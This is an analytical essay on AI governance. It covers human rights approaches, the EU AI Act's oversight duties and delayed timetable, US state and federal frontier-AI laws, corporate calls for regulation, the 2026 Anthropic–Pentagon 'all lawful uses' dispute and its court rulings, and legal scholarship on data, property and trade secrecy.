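A law still needs some standard of right and wrong. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, propose using human rights, which governments have already agreed on and courts already apply. They present this as a way to end ethics washing. Like Wagner, they object that companies can choose and interpret their own principles.

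Yeung and colleagues propose an alternative that covers the whole life of an AI system. Developers would consult the people it affects and consider their rights from the start of the design. They would test the system before and after release, as engineers do with safety-critical software, and keep records that let others check what it did. An independent authority would investigate failures and impose sanctions. The proposal relies on existing rights but also needs new legislation to make these steps compulsory.

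Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, made a similar case in *Governance with Teeth* (2019), though it wanted human rights to strengthen work on ethics rather than abolish it. Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) cited Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China. Google's AI principles did not prevent the project, and pressure from employees and human rights groups seemed to do more to deter it. Dragonfly is not an entirely fair test of the principles, because Google had begun work on it before publishing them.

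A British case shows more clearly what legal rights can add. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned crowds he was in. An ethics board might have discussed whether this was a responsible use of AI, but the Court of Appeal had to apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to interfere with private life only if doing so has a proper basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary. In 2020 the court ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

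The court applied the principle of legality, which *Facial recognition technology* treats as a reason why states have a duty to regulate such systems. However, the court did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it under revised rules.

Human rights law primarily binds states, and the right to private life does not usually give a person a direct claim against a company. Bridges could rely on that right because he was suing a police force. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. A person harmed by a company therefore normally depends on a statute, such as the GDPR or a law against discrimination, to make the right enforceable in court.

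Other objections concern the content of the rights. *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* considers complaints that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract, and rejects these as reasons to abandon them. The charge of individualism still has some force, because data-driven technology can harm a group without doing much measurable damage to any one member. Agreement on a right also does not always settle a technical dispute, as the COMPAS controversy showed.

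Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, also warns of co-optation, in which the powerful adopt the language of rights for their own purposes, and ethics washing could become rights washing. Chatham House, a London research institute, regards ethics and human rights as complementary, with neither able to replace the other. This is close to Bietti's position, and Nemitz could accept most of it. Unlike the defenders of voluntary ethics, however, Nemitz refuses to let companies decide whether essential rules apply to them.

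### How human oversight became law

The European Union has turned one set of ethical principles into legislation, so the two can be compared. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which nobody had a duty to follow. The first of its seven requirements was human agency and oversight. A person might be able to intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or judge its wider effects and decide whether to use it at all. The guidelines recommended more testing and stricter governance the less control people had.

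Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight and applies only to high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

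Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 14, the developer would have to give recruiters a practical way to see why a ranking might be wrong and to override it. Under Article 26, the employer would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that told junior staff never to depart from the ranking would struggle to meet this duty, even if the software had an override button.

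National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. They can demand documents, order the developer to correct the system and remove it from the market. The maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

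A rejected applicant could complain to the authority and, in many cases, ask the employer to explain the software's part in the decision. But the Act gives the applicant no right to damages, so they would have to seek those under other law, such as the rules against employment discrimination. Most developers of high-risk recruitment or credit-scoring software can also assess their own compliance before they sell it, without an outside inspection.

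Turning the principle into law narrowed it. The 2019 guidelines applied to AI generally and invited organisations to consider its broader social and economic effects. Article 14 covers listed uses and concentrates on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But it also identifies who must act and gives a public authority the power to compel them. A court may still have to decide what "effective" oversight means.

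None of this can yet help the applicant, because the rules for high-risk systems are not in force.

### The AI Act's delayed timetable

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them through amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI, and the amended Act applies in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready.

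| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and most rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market |
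| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, 16 months later than first planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than first planned |

The omnibus added a prohibition but delayed the rules that would affect far more companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it from the opposite side to Nemitz, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators postponed the requirements instead of correcting them. Someone who wants stronger protection has reason to be disappointed by the delay itself, because authorities will not be able to enforce human oversight of recruitment software until more than eight years after the ethics guidelines.

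The Act applies sooner to developers of the most powerful models. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act must evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

### Safety frameworks as legal duties

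California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

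SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its framework says. Like the rule against deception that the FTC applied to Cambridge Analytica, it makes a company answerable for its own statements, but it also requires the company to make a statement. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Such a law would not have preserved Google's pledge on weapons. SB 53 covers catastrophic accidents and misuse, which the pledge did not address, and it lets a company weaken its framework if it gives a justification. The $1 million penalty is also small. It equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, while the AI Act's maximum is at least 3 percent of turnover. The law's value therefore depends heavily on whether officials and the public use the information it produces. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi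 and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model. It also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the elements common to the three states' laws.

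### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The first of the three main proposals was the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record shows that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original version in July 2026. That version went further than the state laws on outside review. According to Policy Gradients, large developers would have needed an outside auditor to certify that they followed their own frameworks. For the very largest, a licensed organisation would also have judged whether the framework was adequate, so a company could not have complied just by following a weak one.

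Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, published a summary of a revised version of FRONTIER in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. All three would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have done so in some areas.

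| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of the July bill | Announced by Schiff on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
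| Main control | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with power to block a release |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Nemitz wanted, because public officials would set the standards and check compliance. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs defended it in similar terms: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Under the outline, developers would also face civil penalties and be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

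The draft would also let the government require companies to keep a specified level of human control over the development of new models and to limit how quickly the models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The provision concerns a different kind of human oversight from the European guidelines of 2019, which addressed whether a person could overrule a system's decision.

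All three proposals will have to start again if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a dangerous model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028, at about the same time as the last of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

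## Why technology firms ask for law

Some technology companies have asked for laws that they would have to obey. Microsoft called for a law on facial recognition in 2018, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. Viljoen accepts that such support can lead to meaningful regulation, but she argues that it also protects the parts of a business that the public objects to most.

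### The companies' case

In June 2018 Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports immigrants. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied in July with a blog post asking Congress to regulate facial recognition, although he said the contract did not involve that technology. Smith thought it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to decide what a government could do with their products. He added that it would solve little if one or two companies held back while others kept selling.

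He published detailed proposals that December. He feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between acting responsibly and winning customers, and he wanted the law to set a minimum standard for all of them. Sellers would have to explain the limits of their systems and let outsiders test them for bias. Police would normally need a court order to track a particular person through public places.

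Anthropic made much the same argument for SB 53. It said the leading developers already published safety frameworks, but that without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back as their models grew more powerful. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

Companies also want certainty. In a 2019 newspaper article, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asked for common rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services, and hoped that countries would adopt similar ones. A company that knows the rules in advance can design one product for many markets and has less to fear from sudden policy changes. Zuckerberg wrote the article while the FTC was still deciding how to punish Facebook over Cambridge Analytica.

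These are sound reasons for having a law, but they are not reasons for any particular law. Viljoen points out that companies may offer a modest rule to prevent a stronger one, and may favour rules that established firms can meet more easily than new competitors can. She compares the mood in Silicon Valley to the mood in banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when executives promised they had learned their lesson.

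### What changed at Uber

Her first example is Uber in 2017. That year the press revealed Greyball, a program that Uber had used since about 2014 to evade officials in places that restricted or banned its service, including Boston, Paris and Portland. Uber identified likely officials partly by noting who opened the app around government buildings, and then denied them rides. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. In the same year Waymo sued the company, drivers protested over low pay, and a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at its headquarters.

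Uber's board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate the workplace. In June it adopted all his recommendations, which included appointing an independent chair and improving how the company handled complaints. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, resigned under pressure from investors later that month. Uber also stopped using Greyball against officials.

Viljoen argues that Holder's involvement made Uber look like a reformed company while it kept using pricing and contract terms that squeezed its drivers. Workplace harassment was illegal, but harsh terms for people Uber treated as independent contractors generally were not. By dealing seriously with harassment, Uber could present its treatment of drivers as ordinary business.

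Her evidence that Uber's business model survived is stronger than her evidence about what the board intended. Fowler's complaint was about harassment, so there was no reason to expect Holder to examine drivers' pay. Uber announced separate changes for drivers that June, such as letting passengers tip through the app. These gave drivers some extra income, but Uber still controlled fares and treated drivers as contractors. The board may have sincerely wanted to clean up the company, but the business model would have survived either way.

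### Microsoft's scalpel

Microsoft asked for regulation before it had a scandal of its own. In January 2020 the European Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places, and Google's Sundar Pichai was open to a temporary one. Microsoft's Brad Smith compared a ban to a "meat cleaver" and wanted a "scalpel" that would remove the harmful uses and keep the good ones. He argued that the technology would improve only if companies kept developing it and people kept using it.

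By then Microsoft had refused to supply a Californian police agency, endorsed a Senate bill on commercial facial recognition and published six principles, including one against unlawful discrimination and one on "lawful surveillance". In Viljoen's account, this let Microsoft condemn abuses such as warrantless searches while keeping the rest of the market open. The debate shifted from whether anyone should build the technology to how a responsible company should sell it.

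One of Smith's own proposals supports her reading. A shop that scanned faces would have to put up a clear notice, and the law would then treat anyone who walked in as having consented. That would have given shops a secure legal basis for a practice many customers might dislike.

Microsoft's interest in avoiding a ban does not show that a ban would have been better policy. Facial recognition can help find missing children, and someone with no financial interest in it might also prefer narrow rules to a ban. Microsoft's principle of lawful surveillance also went beyond legal compliance, because the company promised to refuse deployments that it believed would endanger democratic freedoms.

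### Lawful and legitimate

Viljoen's central claim is that the lawfulness response confuses lawful conduct, which no law forbids, with legitimate conduct, which the people affected have good reason to accept. A company identifies some of its practices as unlawful and promises to stop them. It can then defend the rest of its business as legitimate because it is lawful. Viljoen adds that the lawful practices can then seem beyond democratic control, whatever they do to workers or users. David Scalzo, an early investor in the facial recognition company Clearview AI, put this view bluntly when he said that laws must determine what is legal but "you can't ban technology".

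Some of the industry's fiercest critics make it easier for firms to call for law. Viljoen calls these critics' approach "legalist reform", and her main example is Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff describes companies' collection of personal data as lawless and sees the GDPR as an important remedy. But if the problem with surveillance is that it breaks or escapes the law, a company that complies with the GDPR can claim to have fixed it. Facebook withdrew facial recognition in Europe in 2012 under pressure from regulators. In 2018, as the GDPR took effect, it offered the feature to Europeans again, relying on their consent.

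A defender of the companies could reply that obeying the law is what a democracy should ask of them. If voters dislike a lawful practice, they can elect people who will prohibit it, and until then a company has no better guide to what the public will accept. Viljoen thinks this holds only as far as the law expresses what the public wants. Companies help to write some of the laws they later obey, as Amazon did with a privacy law in Virginia, and she doubts that American courts reliably serve the less powerful. She wants political movements to remake the law, including by banning some technologies and business models, rather than treat compliance with existing law as sufficient.

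Her argument can also make it too easy for a critic to fault a company whatever it does. The critic can treat opposition to a law as evidence of hostility to regulation, and support for one as evidence that the company is trying to capture regulation.

### When is support for law sincere?

Motives are hard to observe, and a company may sincerely want a law that would also benefit it. But outsiders can look at what the company gives up and whether it behaves consistently.

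A company can accept a limit before the law requires it. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights. The pledge went further than asking for legislation, because Microsoft would forgo any such sales until Congress acted. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was not selling the technology to US police at the time, so it gave up only future business.

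Executives' public statements can also differ from their companies' lobbying. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license developers of the most powerful AI models. Time reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften parts of the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as competition from China. Still, legislators could learn little from his first appeal about which law OpenAI would accept.

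Support for a particular bill that is close to passing is better evidence that a firm wants to be regulated than a general call for regulation. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was support of this kind, but it required little sacrifice, since the law would oblige competitors to do what Anthropic already did.

A company's support for a bill would be much stronger evidence if the bill stopped one of its profitable products or cost it more than it cost its rivals. None of these companies clearly supported such a bill. For a legislature, though, a bill's content matters more than its supporters' motives, and SB 53 imposes the same duties whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from it.

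### The campaign to override state AI laws

The demand for a single set of rules has become a campaign for preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers usually sell the same model in every state, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. Complying with 50 different laws would also be hardest for small companies, which cannot afford large legal departments.

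These are reasonable arguments for uniformity, but Smith's 2018 proposals asked only for a federal floor, a minimum that states can exceed. Uniform rules also need a ceiling, which can take protection away from people whose states have already passed laws. Whether it does depends on what Congress puts in place of those laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and would not have replaced those laws with federal duties for AI companies. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year.

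In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

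The bills of 2026 offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have imposed duties on large developers over catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Laws that regulate developers directly, such as SB 53, would have been the most exposed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and an AI safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that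 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop the release of unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
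|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | A ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | The Senate removed the ban |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal lawsuits and the loss of some broadband funds | Trump signed it, but it cannot repeal state laws |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | A three-year ban on laws about developing AI models | Other House Democrats rejected it within hours |
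| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | An override of stronger laws in some areas | Trahan's revised version dropped the override |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | An override, combined with new federal duties | Congress had not passed it by early December |

Technology companies and investors have spent heavily on the dispute. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise unlimited sums for election advertising, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised about $125 million that year to support candidates who favour a single national framework. One of the first candidates it opposed was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First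 Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

The industry is therefore divided over which law it wants. The companies that spent the most had not secured preemption by early December 2026. In five months, Trahan had moved from a three-year freeze on state laws to a bill that would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over whether a customer may use an AI model for anything the law allows. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive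 cyber operations. The terms prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

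Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also objected that AI made surveillance possible in "ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When officials had to read these records themselves, the time it took limited how much they could learn. An AI model could combine the records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and the purchase would still be lawful.

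The government answered that elected leaders and the military they command should make these decisions. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The department also said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stressed the practical danger of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

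This is close to Smith's position in 2018, when he preferred elected governments to unelected companies. But Smith was asking for new law to restrict the government's use of his product, while Hegseth was relying on existing law to remove restrictions. In Viljoen's terms, the government equated lawful uses with legitimate ones, and Anthropic disagreed.

If the department decides alone, Americans are protected only by surveillance laws that predate this technology. If Anthropic decides, they depend on a company that voters did not choose and that could later change its terms, as Google did with its weapons pledge. Congress could write both limits into a statute that would bind every supplier.

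OpenAI, by contrast, agreed terms with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Its contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and referred to existing rules on surveillance and human control of weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's refusal cost it government business, and the company puts its total losses in the billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The refusal also brought good publicity. An appeals court order of April 2026, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that the company's app had risen to second in the app store. These gains make the refusal a less clear test of sincerity, though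 they do not prove that he refused for publicity.

### Two courts disagree

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company and on 3 March formally labelled it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

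As Judge Rita Lin said in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* of March 2026, the lawsuits do not decide who should set the limits on military AI. Everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. The court dispute was about the penalties that went beyond switching suppliers.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. In a four-page memo, its only justification, the government had warned that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after installation. It later conceded that the company had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. The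 department had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the penalties. Lin struck down the designation made under one of the two statutes, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. That court upheld the designation on 25 September by two to one. The act covers suppliers that might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors such as foreign spies in mind. The majority held that the act did not require bad intentions, so it was enough that Anthropic might restrict how Claude worked. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that models with too many constraints could shut down during military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

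Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as a defence against deliberate, deceptive subversion. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin's findings also weaken Katsas's concern about shutdowns, because the limits in dispute existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the department used Claude.

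The ruling could affect other suppliers whose standards are stricter than the law. Before it, a company that refused a lawful military use mainly risked losing the contract. Now the department may also be able to keep the company's products out of other contractors' work. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could expose a supplier to this exclusion. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson raised the same concern.

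On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

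## How legal categories helped to create the harms

Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected that American agencies could buy records of people's movements without a warrant. Data brokers can lawfully sell these records because courts, legislators and regulators have let companies collect and trade personal data. Some legal scholars think law similarly helped companies cause many of the harms behind the techlash.

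Viljoen's first criticism of legalist reform in *Technology Ethics in Action* is that reformers who blame the absence of law overlook the law that already shapes how people and companies deal with each other and which of them has more power. Much of that law sorts things into categories, such as "publisher", "product" or "trade secret", and the category chosen can decide who pays for an injury or who may keep a fact hidden.

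### Property as a power to refuse

The argument goes back a century. Robert Hale (1923), who taught at Columbia University, wrote *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* in response to Thomas Nixon Carver, an economist who wanted the government to leave most economic decisions to private individuals. Hale argued that when the government protects property, it forces everyone but the owner to leave a thing alone, even if they could use it peacefully. The owner can then lift the ban for a price.

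The law forbids people to use what others own without the owner's permission. The price of permission may be trivial, such as five cents for a bag of peanuts, but a worker with no money can't pay it. Other people also own the farmland and machinery the worker would need to produce food, so the worker has to accept some employer's terms or go hungry. Workers have power too, because they can refuse to work, and so do customers, because they can refuse to pay. Hale concluded that each person's income depends on how strongly they can pressure others and resist pressure themselves.

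Hale did not think that calling a transaction coercive was a reason to condemn it. He applied the word even to the high wages that workers win by threatening to leave. He argued that a government cannot stay neutral about who gets what, because it has already influenced the outcome by enforcing property and contracts.

A social network has a similar power to refuse. It can shut out anyone who rejects its terms, and the law protects its control of its servers. A user can leave, but that may mean losing touch with friends or customers who stay, while one departure barely affects the network. The terms users nominally agree to reflect this imbalance in power.

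### How data becomes capital

Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, extended this kind of analysis to wealth in *The Code of Capital* (2019). She argued that a piece of land or a promise to pay becomes capital when lawyers give it certain legal qualities. The holder may get priority over rival claimants, lasting protection, rights that bind strangers as well as the parties to a contract, and a way to convert the asset into cash. In Viljoen's summary, global inequality arises less because owners escape the law than because they use it to keep the rewards and pass the risks to others.

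Companies profit from data even though nobody can own a bare fact under American law. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen examined how they do this. She used the term "informational capitalism" for an economy in which firms profit mainly by controlling data, networks and information processing. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), Amy Kapczynski built on Cohen's book to identify the laws that support this control.

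Kapczynski was also replying to Shoshana Zuboff's different account in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). According to Zuboff, Google discovered around 2002 that data left over from people's searches could help predict which advertisements they would click. The company then claimed more and more of human experience as free raw material, much as British capitalists had operated in distant colonies. Zuboff called lawlessness a critical factor in its success.

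Kapczynski thinks a rule that lets companies take a resource if they reach it first is still a legal rule. A legislature could have given people a right to refuse data collection, or given the public a claim on the data. She also thinks Zuboff concentrates too much on the manipulation of individuals and says too little about monopoly, workers and the poor. In the best-known study of psychologically targeted advertising, companies had to target about 7,700 people to gain one extra purchase.

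Zuboff was right about some companies. Aleksandr Kogan's app collected Facebook users' identities after promising not to, and Uber used its Greyball software to evade officials. But enforcing the rules these firms broke would not have affected most commercial data collection.

### The click that counts as agreement

Suppose Ana, a caterer in the United States, joins a video-sharing service to advertise her business. She ticks a box to accept terms she has not read. A court will generally treat the tick as a binding contract if the service made the terms reasonably noticeable. Congress helped make such contracts enforceable in 2000 by passing a statute, known as E-Sign, that stopped courts from rejecting a contract merely because it was electronic.

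The same click also counts as consent to data collection. The FTC could have treated some collection as unfair even when users had agreed to it, but for years it mostly accepted collection that companies disclosed and users agreed to. Kapczynski regards such consent as almost meaningless, since Ana cannot know what a network of phones, apps and sensors will record or what someone may later infer from it.

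The older privacy protections that judges developed do little to help Ana. In 1970 New York's highest court ruled on a lawsuit by Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner whom General Motors had investigated. It held that the company did not invade his privacy merely by questioning his acquaintances, although tapping his telephone would have. Kapczynski sees such rulings as part of the legal basis for today's data trade.

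The contract also restricts Ana. It may require her to take disputes to private arbitration, and some services' terms forbid research that could reveal how their systems work. When Kapczynski wrote, breaking such terms could be a crime under some courts' reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so misusing information a person is entitled to obtain is not in itself a federal crime.

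### Data that Ana does not own and the firm can hide

The service now has a record of what Ana watches, where she films and who her customers are. She does not own that record, because copyright does not protect facts and courts have been reluctant to create other property rights for the people the data describes.

Cohen and Kapczynski trace this reluctance partly to *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors at UCLA treated John Moore for leukaemia and, without telling him, used his cells to develop a patented cell line whose products were potentially worth billions of dollars. California's Supreme Court let him sue over the doctor's failure to disclose his interests, but refused to treat the cells as Moore's property because it feared that property claims would discourage medical research. Kapczynski points out that the court decided who could profit from a commodity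 that existed either way, though people often read the decision as a refusal to turn the body into a commodity.

The service can protect its control through trade secrecy. This covers information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An influential 1939 summary of the law limited trade secrets to information in continuous use in a business. A 1979 model statute, which most states later adopted, dropped that limit and also covered the results of failed research. Since 2016, federal law has also let companies sue over stolen secrets.

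Ana's record and the formula that ranks her videos can both qualify. The law therefore treats the data as free for the service to collect from her, but protects it once the service has it. Contracts with advertisers and app developers add to the service's control over the data. A contract binds only those who sign it, but it can work almost like property if everyone who might get the data has to sign one.

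Giving Ana ownership would not necessarily fix this. Many intellectual property scholars opposed the idea because people would probably sign away their rights with the same click, which would make the sale look even more legitimate.

### The secret score in State v. Loomis

Trade secrecy developed to protect companies from competitors, but it can also affect people who have no interest in copying a product. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with it. At sentencing, the judge referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, claimed trade secrecy and would not reveal how the program weighed the answers used to produce the scores.

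In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a method he was not allowed to see. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers behind his score and that the judge had other grounds for the decision. It also said that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must receive a written warning about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

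The warning to judges that they could not see how the program worked was a poor substitute for letting a defendant test it. A court could have let a defence expert examine the method under an order not to disclose it, as courts do in commercial lawsuits.

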